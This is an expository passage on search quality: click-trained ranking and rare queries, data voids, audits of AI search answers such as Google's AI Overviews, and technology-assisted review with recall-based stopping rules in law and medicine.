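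Mao and colleagues split the expert-judged queries of the public Baidu log by frequency and found a much wider gap. Without correction, DCG@10 was 8.87 for the more frequent queries and 4.20 for the rest. But DCG isn't adjusted for the number of relevant documents, and popular queries may have more of them. They also used the language model released with the dataset, and their overall scores of 6.2 to 6.4 are below what Hager and colleagues measured for random order.

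Mao and colleagues' own correction, which covers features such as the height and media type of a result, raised DCG in the top five results from 5.03 to 5.73 for frequent queries but lowered it from 3.06 to 2.89 for rare ones. The method searches for statistically significant patterns in the clicks, and they think it finds them more easily for frequent queries.

Developers can also stop popular queries from dominating the training. A team in a 2023 contest on the Baidu log, in *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023), multiplied the loss for each example by

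$$w_q=\frac{\alpha+1}{\beta+\text{freq}_q}$$

where $\text{freq}_q$ is the number of times the query occurs and the team chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If both are 10, a query that occurs once has a weight of 1. One that occurs 1,000 times has a weight of 0.011 per occurrence, so all 1,000 together count as much as 11 single queries. This gives rare queries a larger share of the training without adding any clicks to them.

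Model-written labels add information about rare queries, but only for documents that someone chooses to label. Yu and colleagues combined these labels with clicks, adjusting the weight of each according to how often people typed the query. They report better rankings for frequent, moderately frequent and rare queries.

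## What audits of public search and answer services show

Few search companies release logs like Baidu's, so outside researchers can audit most public services only by choosing questions, submitting them to the live service and comparing its answers with answers they trust. The same method works for paid products such as legal research tools.

An audit tests the product people use, including parts the operator has never described. But auditors can't see the index, so when a service misses a page, they can't tell whether it ranked the page too low or never indexed it. Without the training data, they also can't tell whether a failed query was unlike those the model was trained on. And because they have no traffic records, they don't know how many people make such queries.

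### When there is nothing good to find

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines data voids as searches for which the relevant material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. Whatever does exist ranks high because the search engine has little else to show. One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of listings that software generates for every town in the country. Anyone could have gotten a website about the town onto the first page with little effort.

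Most voids involve rare queries, but a rare query can suddenly become common. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, another Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit who wanted to blame the left-wing Antifa movement had influenced the first page of results. Not every rare query is a void, because a fact can be well documented even if nobody has asked about it for years.

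In May 2024, Google extended AI Overviews, machine-written answers that appear above the ordinary results, to everyone in the United States. People soon shared absurd answers, including one to "How many rocks should I eat?" Google's blog post *AI Overviews: About last week* said that practically nobody had asked this before and that few web pages discussed it seriously. A maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the topic, and the overview linked to that copy.

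Better training doesn't help a service answer a question about eating rocks if nobody has written a serious page on the subject, just as it doesn't help with questions that the Swahili Wikipedia can't answer. Pages on the dangers of swallowing stones presumably existed, though, so this case isn't purely one of missing pages. Where there is no good page, the service can only decline to answer until someone writes one. Google chose to detect nonsensical queries and show no overview for them.

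Other errors had different causes. The advice to use glue to keep cheese on pizza came from a discussion forum, though the web presumably has plenty of sound advice about pizza. In a few cases, the language model misinterpreted a page. Google had tested the feature on samples of typical queries before launch, but such samples include very few unusual queries.

People can also create a data void and fill it themselves. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, based on a contest he had made up. A day later, Google's answer ranked him first and cited the contest.

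#### How common are voids?

For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared as links on social media and ran each one on Google three times between October 2023 and September 2024. At the time, Google placed a warning above results when it had little confidence in their overall quality. The warning appeared for 0.021% of the queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third, although the average quality score of the websites barely changed (from 0.782 to 0.792 out of 1).

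They then trained a classifier on the pages with warnings, and it flagged between 0.44% and 1.16% of all result pages as low-quality voids. This estimate is fragile because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pages would produce a similar rate even if there were no voids, and annotators checked only its 20 most confident predictions. A simpler measure, which counted pages with an average website score of 0.5 or less, gave a similar range of 0.63% to 0.83%. But only 18% of the pages that carried Google's warning in the first round scored that low, so the two measures may identify different pages. Neither measure can distinguish a void from a retrieval failure, since Google may have missed better websites when it returned a page of poor ones.

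### The Oumi test of AI Overviews

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. One of them asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The Times article, also published in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. But it also reports that the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

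Few of the errors can be due to data voids. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) kept a question only if two annotators independently gave the same answer and their sources came from at least two websites. So when an overview got one of these questions wrong, the service had almost always failed to find, choose or read material that existed.

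The newspaper's examples include different kinds of failure. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987 instead of 1986. It linked to a Facebook post that didn't give the date, an imprecise travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, although a Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in 1986. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google said there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. In that case, the search had found the right site and the error came later. Oumi's published results don't divide the errors by cause, so the 9% is not an error rate for retrieval.

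#### What Oumi counted

The percentages are based on only some of the 4,326 searches. According to the company's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi graded an answer only if all its links pointed to specific passages that the software could retrieve. For Gemini 3, this left 1,609 answers, or 37% of the questions. Of those answers, 39% were both correct and fully supported.

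To compare the two models, Oumi used the 158 questions for which it had a gradable answer from each.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The last row matches the newspaper's figures, but it gives shares of all answers. The newspaper describes them as shares of the correct answers, which would be 42% and 60%. The rise in accuracy amounts to about eight questions and could easily be chance. The rise in answers with unsupported claims amounts to about 30 questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

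An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi's checking model compared claims with the passages that Google cited, but Webb acknowledges that AI Overviews may also use other text from the same pages. An answer failed if it contained even one unsupported detail, and answers averaged three claims each. Overall, 67% of claims had support. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of support, about 30% of three-claim answers would pass.

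Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, describes a newer analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support, compared with one in three in Oumi's test. The gap could come from different questions, a different standard of support or changes to the product, so neither figure should be treated as a fixed property of AI Overviews.

#### Google's objections

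A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for.

The objection that some reference answers are wrong has some merit at this level of accuracy. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources disagree. If Google's answer was right every time the reference answer was wrong, about a third of the measured errors would be due to mistakes in the test.

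Google prefers the cleaned set of 1,000 questions introduced in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). Late in the cleaning, its developers removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions while reconciling conflicting sources, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0% to 56.5%. A gain of 2.5 points is small for a model that still fails on so many questions, but it would remove more than a quarter of the errors for a service with a 9% error rate.

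Readers of the newspaper's article also asked how one AI system could reliably grade another. Webb reports that a person checked the model's verdicts on 25 correct overviews and found error rates of 0% and about 3% for its two kinds of mistake. The sample is small, but mistakes at these rates couldn't explain why a third of all claims lacked support.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a study by Oumi that didn't test whether people would have done better with the ordinary search results. Someone reading those results could also have trusted the wrong page about the Marley museum.

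### Multiplying the error rate by all searches

Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and the newspaper concluded that it gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Nine percent of five trillion is 450 billion a year, or about 51 million an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives half that number, up to 225 billion a year, presumably by assuming that half of all searches produce an overview.

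A sound estimate would add up the errors over different kinds of query:

$$E=N\sum_b t_b\,a_b\,e_b$$

$N$ is the number of searches, $t_b$ is the share of searches that belong to kind $b$, $a_b$ is the share of kind-$b$ searches that get an AI Overview, and $e_b$ is the share of those overviews that are wrong. The newspaper's calculation in effect sets $a_b$ to 1 and $e_b$ to 9% for every kind of search. But overviews appear only when Google's systems determine that they would be especially helpful, according to the company's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

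The 9% comes from questions that OpenAI selected for difficulty. Annotators looked at four answers from earlier models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. They would keep about 4% of questions for which each answer had a 99% chance of being right, and about 94% of those for which each had a 50% chance. The test therefore contains almost no easy questions, while many real searches are easy.

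This doesn't prove that the true error rate is below 9%. The earlier models answered from memory, whereas AI Overviews can look things up, so some questions that were hard for those models are easy for a search engine. SimpleQA also excludes questions whose answers change or have more than one correct form, which are difficult in other ways. One man asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news story about the death. SimpleQA could not have included that question because it covers only what was known by the end of 2023.

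If a tenth of overviews answer questions like SimpleQA's, and 9% of those are wrong, then an error rate of 1% among the rest gives an overall rate of 1.8%, and an error rate of 15% gives 14.4%. Oumi's result is compatible with both overall rates. Robertson and colleagues use a similar calculation to estimate that there are 38.5 million data voids a day on Google, although they acknowledge that their queries don't represent real searches.

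SimpleQA is more informative about rare questions than about searches in general. One of its questions is whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985, which few people have probably ever asked. If most of its questions are that rare, 91% is encouraging for rare questions with a documented answer. But many of SimpleQA's questions may be unusually easy to look up, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326.

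### Eight services and 200 news articles

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes an earlier audit by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The Tow Center took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and deliberately chose an excerpt from each article for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the top three results. It gave each excerpt to eight AI search services and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address.

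The services gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity's free version was wrong 37% of the time, and Grok 3 was wrong 94% of the time. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses. Grok 3 gave links that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 responses.

These rates aren't a fair comparison of AI services with Google. The researchers kept only excerpts that Google could place, which fixed its score at 100%. Perplexity would have scored 100% if they had selected excerpts by its successes instead. Exact quotations also suit keyword matching very well, and few people search with them.

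Some publishers had blocked the services' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so the missing article may not have been in the index. But no publisher had blocked Copilot, which still declined more questions than it answered. Ten of the publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, yet Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. An outsider can't tell how often the retriever missed the article and how often the language model received it but didn't use it.

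The researchers ran each query once, in February 2025. They expected that repeating the same prompts would often produce different answers. The services have also changed since then, so the percentages apply only to early 2025.

### Health answers

According to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, The Guardian ran a range of medical searches and showed the resulting AI Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient groups. Several reviewers found incorrect or misleading guidance, including in an answer about pancreatic cancer. Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful.

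On 11 January 2026, The Guardian (2026) reported that Google had removed some of its health summaries after the investigation. In another Guardian article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reports that the company plays down its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong.

The investigation and Google's reply can both be right. If one health overview in 1,000 is dangerous, the vast majority are fine, but reporters who try enough searches will still find bad ones. Expert review is good evidence that particular answers were wrong, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the reporters chose the searches. Removing an overview fixes only the queries it covered, so similar questions that no reporter tried may still get the same bad advice.

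Counting wrong answers also doesn't show how many people acted on them. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance harms someone, no record of it exists outside the platform, so independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

### Rare queries and common ones

None of these audits breaks down its results by how common the queries are, so they can't show whether public services do worse on tail queries, as the reranker trained on Baidu's clicks did.

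Robertson and colleagues come closest to measuring how rare queries are. They found that Google's banner for searches with no good matches was more likely to appear for longer queries and for queries with fewer estimated matches. Rare queries probably tend to have both properties, but neither property measures how often people search for a query. Golebiewski and boyd worked at Microsoft and could check Bing's records, so they could say that hardly anyone searched for Harrold-Oklaunion. Outsiders can use Google Trends, which Google cites as evidence that nobody asked about eating rocks, but it shows relative interest rather than the number of searches.

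Auditors without logs could still learn something by asking a live service the same question about famous and obscure people, as researchers have done with retrievers they run themselves. But fame is only a rough guide to how often people search for someone.

A proper audit would need a random sample of real searches with their frequencies, either from the operator or from volunteers who agree to have their searches recorded. A plain random sample would contain mostly common queries, so auditors would have to divide queries into frequency bands and sample each separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, they would need about 430 graded answers in each band.

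They would also have to search independently for a good answer to each query, perhaps in specialist databases, to distinguish voids from retrieval failures. They should also count searches that produce no overview, since giving no answer is the right response to some voids. They would need to run each query several times on different days because the answers vary.

Privacy is a serious obstacle, because a rare query can identify the person who typed it. Outside researchers could get around this by grading the answers inside the company and publishing only the totals for each band.

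## Studies of professional search where a miss is costly

Outside auditors can't open a public search engine's index to see what it missed. Lawyers and medical researchers can often check for misses, because once they have gathered a collection, they can read a random sample of what the software left out. They also stand to lose more from a miss.

In a lawsuit, each side can send the other a request for production, which describes the documents it wants. The recipient must search its own emails and files and hand over what matches. American rules require a reasonable search in proportion to what is at stake, not a perfect one. But a single email may decide a case, and the people searching may have a reason to miss it.

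A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and often combines their results. Suppose 20 trials of equal size have tested a drug. It lowered blood pressure by 10 points in 15 of them and did nothing in the other five, so the average reduction is 7.5 points. If a search misses five trials at random, the average will probably stay near 7.5, but if it misses the five in which the drug did nothing, the average rises to 10.

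Expert keyword searching is a poor standard of comparison. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes an early study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents on 51 requests. They searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20%. Roughly 80% of what they retrieved was relevant, so they could not have told from the results how much they had missed.

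### The review loop

In technology-assisted review, a classifier learns from the reviewer's decisions and chooses what the reviewer reads next. The version that Cormack and Grossman describe works like this:

1. The reviewer supplies one relevant document. A description of the subject will also do, and the software treats it as a relevant document.
2. The software draws 100 random documents from the collection and temporarily labels them irrelevant.
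3. It trains a classifier on all the labelled documents. The classifier learns which words tend to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones.
4. It discards the temporary labels and shows the reviewer the unread document with the highest score.
5. The reviewer marks the document as relevant or not, and the software adds it to the training examples.
6. The software goes back to step 2 with a slightly larger batch, until someone decides to stop.

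The batches grow by a tenth each time, rounded up, so the reviewer reads one document, then two, then three, and early mistakes do little harm. Some of the temporary labels will be wrong. If 0.25% of the collection is relevant, the 100 random documents include at least one relevant document in about 22% of rounds. But the software draws a new set each round, so these errors don't stay in the training data, unlike the false negatives in MS MARCO.

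This method avoids much of the mismatch between training and use that affects general search engines, because the classifier learns from decisions about the same request and collection it searches. But it has a different mismatch, because apart from the temporary labels, the classifier learns only from documents that someone has read, and after the start it selects those documents itself.

### Does the starting set blind the classifier?

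Suppose a company's managers discussed a secret price agreement by email and kept the agreed prices in spreadsheets. If the lawyers start the review with a few of the emails as training examples, the classifier may learn that relevant documents look like emails and rank the spreadsheets at the bottom of the list.

Schieneman and Gricks argued in 2013 that hand-picked training examples may not represent all the relevant documents. Some supporters of random selection went further and wanted the entire training set to be random. In 2014, Cormack and Grossman's *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* compared three ways of training the classifier.

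In passive learning, the reviewer labels randomly chosen documents, the classifier is trained on them, and the reviewer then reads the documents it ranks highest. In simple active learning, the reviewer instead labels the documents whose classification is least certain, until training ends and the main review begins. In continuous active learning, the reviewer always reads the documents that currently score highest, and training continues throughout the review.

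They simulated eight reviews, four from a TREC evaluation and four from real legal matters. The collections held between about 290,000 and 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25% to 3.92% were relevant. They used batches of 1,000 documents, and used labels from earlier reviews in place of a human reviewer. The table shows how many documents, in thousands, the reviewer had to read to reach 75% recall, including those read for training.

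| Matter | Relevant documents | Keyword start, then continuous learning | Random start, then continuous learning | Random training throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 2,454 | 6 | 6 | 56 |
| 202 | 9,514 | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 1,826 | 6 | 637 | 99 |
| 207 | 8,850 | 11 | 12 | 35 |
| A | 4,001 | 11 | 15 | 85 |
| B | 6,236 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 1,170 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 15,926 | 18 | 19 | 37 |

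Training on randomly chosen documents throughout did worse than the keyword start every time, even though the figures in the last column are for a reviewer who stopped training at the best possible moment. Simple active learning came close to continuous learning when training stopped at that moment, but it could do far worse when training stopped at another point. In Matter 201, stopping after 2,000 documents instead of 5,000 raised the total from 7,000 to 237,000.

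In Matter 203, a random start failed because the 1,000 random documents included only two relevant ones, too few for the classifier to learn from. The reviewer had to read 637,000 documents, or 88% of the collection, to reach 75% recall. Reading in random order would have required only about 543,000.

#### How far the classifier moved from its keywords

The same experiment gives some direct evidence on the blindness question. The keyword search for Matter 201 was "pre-pay" or "swap", and it matched only 44% of the relevant documents. By the time the review reached 75% recall, at least two-fifths of the relevant documents it had found must have contained neither keyword. In Matter C, the keywords matched 26%, so about two-thirds of those found must have been outside the original search. The classifier can find these documents because relevant emails contain many words besides the keywords,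 and it can use any of them to find more documents.

Cormack and Grossman also argue that a random sample can miss a whole type of relevant document. They imagine a collection of 1,000,000 emails, 10,000 of them relevant, and 100,000 spreadsheets, 1,000 of them relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would have about ten relevant emails and, on average, one relevant spreadsheet. There is about a 37% chance that the sample would have no relevant spreadsheets, in which case the classifier might learn to treat spreadsheets as irrelevant. A lawyer who knows that the spreadsheets exist can find a few by searching for them.

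Their later work with a single starting document also suggests that the choice of first example has little lasting effect. They started reviews of the four TREC matters from the top BM25 result, a relevant document chosen at random, or the text of the request. All three versions generally reached moderate recall with less reading than the 2014 method, and matched it at very high recall. A lasting effect should have produced larger differences between these reviews.

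A search can reach high overall recall and still miss a whole category of relevant documents, just as a system can have a good average score and still fail on one group of queries. Cormack and Grossman (2015) tested for this in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, using simulations on subjects with several distinct parts, or facets. They report that continuous active learning efficiently reached high recall on each facet as well as overall.

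#### What the simulations leave open

Cormack and Grossman developed continuous active learning and advocate its use, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. Their 2014 simulations also relied on earlier reviews for labels. For the four TREC matters, the training labels came from an earlier team's review that used much the same method. If that team had overlooked a kind of document, the simulated reviewer marked it irrelevant too, though TREC's own assessors supplied the labels for measuring recall. For the four legal matters, documents that the original reviewers never saw counted as irrelevant in training. The simulations measured recall against the documents finally produced to the other side, so a category that the original review missed entirely could not lower it.

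The 75% target also leaves out the documents that are hardest to find. In all eight simulations, new relevant documents became noticeably scarcer after about 70% recall. Unusual documents are probably more common in the last quarter of relevant documents to be found than in the first.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that starting with keywords doesn't confine the classifier to those keywords, as long as the review continues. They are weaker evidence about documents that share almost no vocabulary with the rest, such as messages in code or in another language. For those, a lawyer's knowledge of the case may help more than any rule for choosing examples. Learning can fail completely when a subject has no relevant training examples. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier test on news articles in which the classifier scored approximately zero on the two subjects that had none.

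### What courts have accepted

American courts have permitted such software, as in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, and required it, as in *EORHB v. HOA Holdings*, according to Fast Forward Labs' *active learning in the law* (2016). In Australia, a January 2017 practice note from the Supreme Court of Victoria approved all three training methods, according to Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2018), so that court did not insist on random training. Grossman and Cormack's *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) describes large-scale litigation in Ireland in which human assessors used two different continuous-learning tools on the same documents.

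The U.S. Department of Justice has been more cautious. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) note in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that the model agreement of its Antitrust Division covers only reviews in which training ends before the main review begins. They attribute this limit to the lack of a statistically valid rule for stopping a review in which training continues throughout.

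Even when a search method is permitted, an American lawyer has to certify that the particular search was reasonable, and stopping too early could undermine that certification. Lewis and colleagues also cite a 2018 ruling in an airline antitrust case as an example of courts sanctioning parties that missed their stated search targets.

### Which papers go missing

Simulations use labels that already exist, so they can't show what a new review would overlook. In *Searching for Test Case Prioritization Schemes*, Yu, Carver and colleagues (2019) did a real review of methods for deciding which software tests to run first. A database search returned 8,349 papers. Using a tool called FAST2, one of the researchers read 470 titles and abstracts in three hours and picked 242 papers. They estimated that screening would have taken 53 hours without the tool. After reading the full texts, they kept 239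 of the 242 papers.

Six graduate students then screened 783 of the 8,349 papers by hand and found 39 relevant papers that the review lacked. The review had therefore missed 14% of the 278 known relevant papers. FAST2 had never shown the reader 27 of the 39, and the reader had seen and rejected the other 12. Better ranking could not have prevented those 12 misses, but a second reader might have.

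Hand screening also missed relevant papers. The students' majority verdicts missed 14 that the review with FAST2 had found, or about 5% of the relevant papers among the 783.

#### Did the missing papers matter?

Yu and colleagues sorted the papers into seven categories by the information each method used, such as source code or past test results. The mixture among the 39 missing papers was quite different from that among the 239. They suggest that the classifier favours whatever is common among the relevant papers it has already seen, which is the effect that critics of hand-picked starting sets feared. Some of the difference could be chance, though, because there were only 39 missing papers across the seven categories.

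The 39 missing papers did not change the review's conclusions. The review had found 15 papers suitable for its purpose and drawn 12 techniques from them. Only one of the missing papers was also suitable, and its technique resembled one already on the list. This was partly luck, since that paper could have contained a thirteenth technique. Yu and colleagues advise against using the tool for studies that count how many papers there are of each kind, because a skewed sample would directly distort the counts.

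The true number of missing papers may also be higher than 39. The students checked only papers that matched a narrower search requiring a word beginning with "prioriti". About 7,400 papers fell outside that search and FAST2 never showed them to anyone. This unchecked group would include papers that describe test prioritization in other words. If 0.5% of the group were relevant, 37 more papers would be missing, and the review would have found 76% of the relevant papers instead of 86%.

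#### Papers that the first search never returned

A classifier can rank only the papers it receives, and in medicine those usually come from a Boolean query, which combines search terms with "and", "or" and "not". In *From Little Things Big Things Grow*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2022) collected 40 such queries that a senior information specialist had written for published reviews. On PubMed alone, the queries returned 75.5% of the studies included in the reviews. A classifier that found 90% of the included studies among those results would find only 68% of all the included studies.

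The actual reviewers did better than that because they had other ways to find papers. Many searched several databases, and they could also follow citations forwards and backwards from papers they already had, a method called snowballing. When Wang and colleagues simulated snowballing, it found at least one more included study for 34 of the 40 reviews, but required screening about 1,000 extra papers per review. Snowballing helps find unusual papers because it follows citations, so a missing paper need not share any vocabulary with the query.

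The same collection gives a reason to distrust some simulations of the starting set. Information specialists begin with a few example papers, 15 on average in this collection. Researchers without access to these examples had instead used studies that each review finally included. But only 36.3% of the real examples ended up in the reviews. Some of the others may have covered the right subject without meeting the review's conditions, for instance because they weren't randomised trials. A simulation that starts only with included studies therefore gives the software better examples than it would get in practice.

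### Deciding when to stop

A reviewer who stops too early misses relevant documents, but stopping too late wastes much of the effort the software was meant to save. Because the number of relevant documents is unknown, many stopping rules rely on signs that few are left.

A simple rule is to stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, note earlier findings that this often gives low recall or saves little work. A short run of irrelevant documents is weak evidence that no relevant ones remain. If 1% of the next documents were relevant, a reviewer reading them in random order would still have a 61% chance of seeing 50 irrelevant ones in a row. A group of unusual relevant documents may also lie much further down the ranking, after a long stretch of irrelevant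 ones.

Grossman and Cormack favour continuing the review until the irrelevant documents outnumber the relevant ones by more than 1,000. Under this rule, a reviewer who has found 300 relevant documents would stop after reading about 1,600. They report that the rule works well, but it offers no guarantee for a particular case.

The knee method compares the rate of discovery early in the review with the recent rate. Suppose the first 1,000 documents included 280 relevant ones and the next 1,000 included 20. The method adds 1 to the second count to avoid dividing by zero, which gives a ratio of about 13. The review stops because this exceeds 6, the usual threshold once 150 or more relevant documents have been found. With only 50 found, the threshold is 106, because a few late discoveries could easily change the ratio.

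#### Guarantees from a random sample

The target method provides a guarantee on recall by withholding some known relevant documents from the classifier. A reviewer reads random documents until ten relevant ones turn up, then starts the review from scratch with those ten hidden. The review ends when it has found all ten again. If the review had reached a recall of only 70%, each hidden document would have a 70% chance of being among those found, and the chance of finding all ten would be $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. The drawback is that the reviewer may have to read a large random sample first. If 0.25% of the collection is relevant, finding ten relevant documents takes about 4,000 random ones.

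It may seem enough to stop when the review has found eight of the ten, if the aim is 80% recall. Lewis and colleagues explain why this widely used rule falls short. The reviewer checks after every batch and stops the first time the sample reaches the target, so a lucky early run of sample documents ends the review. Recall at that point will be below 80% whenever eight or more of the ten sample documents happen to lie within the easiest 80% to find:

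$$P(\text{recall}<0.8)=\sum_{i=8}^{10}\binom{10}{i}0.8^{i}\,0.2^{10-i}\approx 0.68$$

The rule therefore misses its target about two times in three. Lewis and colleagues propose requiring the reviewer to find more of the relevant documents in the sample before stopping. If the sample has 30 relevant documents, the reviewer would need to find 28 of them to have 95% confidence in a recall of 80%. They also show that a larger sample usually reduces the total work, because with a small one the reviewer has to read far past the target to be safe.

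#### When reviewers disagree

These figures depend on someone's opinion of what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack say that if two competent reviewers each pick 100 documents from a collection, they will typically have only about 67 in common. If we treated one reviewer's choices as correct, the other's recall would be about 67%. A measured recall of 75% can therefore be an excellent result, and a promise of 95% may mean little unless the same person judges both the search and the sample.

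### A sample with nothing in it

Many reviews end with a check of a sample of the unread documents. Suppose the reviewers have found 300 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. They read 1,500 of the unread documents, chosen at random, and find nothing relevant. The share of unread documents that are relevant, which lawyers call elusion, appears to be zero.

The sample can't prove that, but it can limit how many relevant documents are likely to remain. If a share $p$ of the unread documents is relevant, the chance of finding none in 1,500 is about $(1-p)^{1500}$. To get the 95% upper limit, we look for the share at which this chance drops to 5%:

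$$(1-p)^{1500}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{1500}=0.2\%$$

Up to about 200 relevant documents could remain among the 100,000. If there were more, a sample with no relevant documents would turn up less than 5% of the time. Those 200 would be only 0.2% of the 100,000, but the reviewers found only 300 relevant documents. If 200 remain, recall is 300/500, or 60%.

| Relevant documents found | Lowest recall consistent with the sample |
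|---|---|
| 300 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 3,000 | 94% |

The same empty sample is therefore reassuring in a case with thousands of relevant documents, but much less so in a case with a few hundred. To be confident of 95% recall, the reviewers with 300 documents would have to show that fewer than 16 were missing, which would take an empty sample of about 17,000.

Small categories are especially easy to miss. If the only relevant documents left unread are 40 invoices, the sample of 1,500 has a 55% chance of including none of them. Reviewers who suspect that a category is missing would do better to sample it separately, for example by reading only invoices.

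The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every relevant document in the sample. If the reviewer overlooks 30% of them, the limit rises from about 200 to about 285. The limit also covers only the unread pile. Lawyers often use keywords to shrink a collection before review, and Grossman and Cormack complain that quality checks all too often ignore the documents excluded at that stage. If the lawyers in this example had already discarded half a million documents, the sample could not be used to estimate how many of those were relevant.

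### Stopping when the answer is stable

Recall counts every relevant document equally, but a review may not need them all to answer its question. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose to stop screening documents once the conclusion is clear. They tested this on reviews of diagnostic tests, asking whether a test detects more than 75% of people with a disease (sensitivity) and whether it wrongly flags fewer than 10% of people without it (false positive rate).

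After each relevant study, their main method combines the results so far into an estimate $\hat p$ with a 95% margin of error $m$. It stops as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold $\theta$:

$$\hat p+m<\theta\quad\text{or}\quad\hat p-m>\theta$$

If the first six studies give a sensitivity of 85% with a margin of 7 points, the interval runs from 78% to 92%. The whole interval is above 75%, so the review stops. With a margin of 12 points, the interval would start at 73%, and the review would continue.

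The table compares this method with an aggressive version of the knee method on 135 questions from published reviews. "Agreement" is how often the conclusion at the stopping point matched the conclusion from all the studies.

| | Agreement | Documents left unread | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, stable conclusion | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0.31 |
| False positive rate, knee method | 99.3% | 74.7% | 0.91 |
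| Sensitivity, stable conclusion | 92.6% | 74.1% | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity, knee method | 98.1% | 74.7% | 0.91 |

Fewer than half of the relevant studies were usually enough to reach the right conclusion. The new method's advantage over older methods depended on the measure. For the false positive rate, it left more documents unread but led to slightly more wrong conclusions. For sensitivity, the knee method reached the right conclusion more often and left slightly more documents unread. The new method doesn't reduce reading when the interval never meets the threshold, and for sensitivity it failed to stop early on 22% of the questions.

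The method also checks repeatedly and stops at the first success, like the flawed recall rule that Lewis and colleagues criticise. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is therefore higher than 5%. Because the classifier decides the order of the studies, the early ones may be more alike than the later ones, which would make their agreement less informative than it looks.

The greatest risk is missing rare findings. Fletcher and Stevenson warn that their estimates may be unstable for rare diseases, which have few studies, and their test excluded questions with fewer than five usable studies. The same stopping rule would also be dangerous in a review of a drug's side effects. Suppose only one of 40 studies reports a rare but fatal reaction. A reviewer who had read a random 31% of the studies would have a 31% chance of having seen that report, and the drug's average benefit could look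 stable without it. In a lawsuit, the other side is entitled to the documents themselves, so a stable conclusion wouldn't be a good reason to stop searching.

### Ranked search in medicine and law

Doctors and lawyers also run ordinary searches in which they read only the first few results. *Best Match* (Fiorini and colleagues, 2018) describes the click-trained ranking of the same name that PubMed uses for such searches. BM25 produces a first ranking, and a learned model then reorders the top results. The model's most important signals include how often people have used an article, the article's date and type, and how well its text matches the query.

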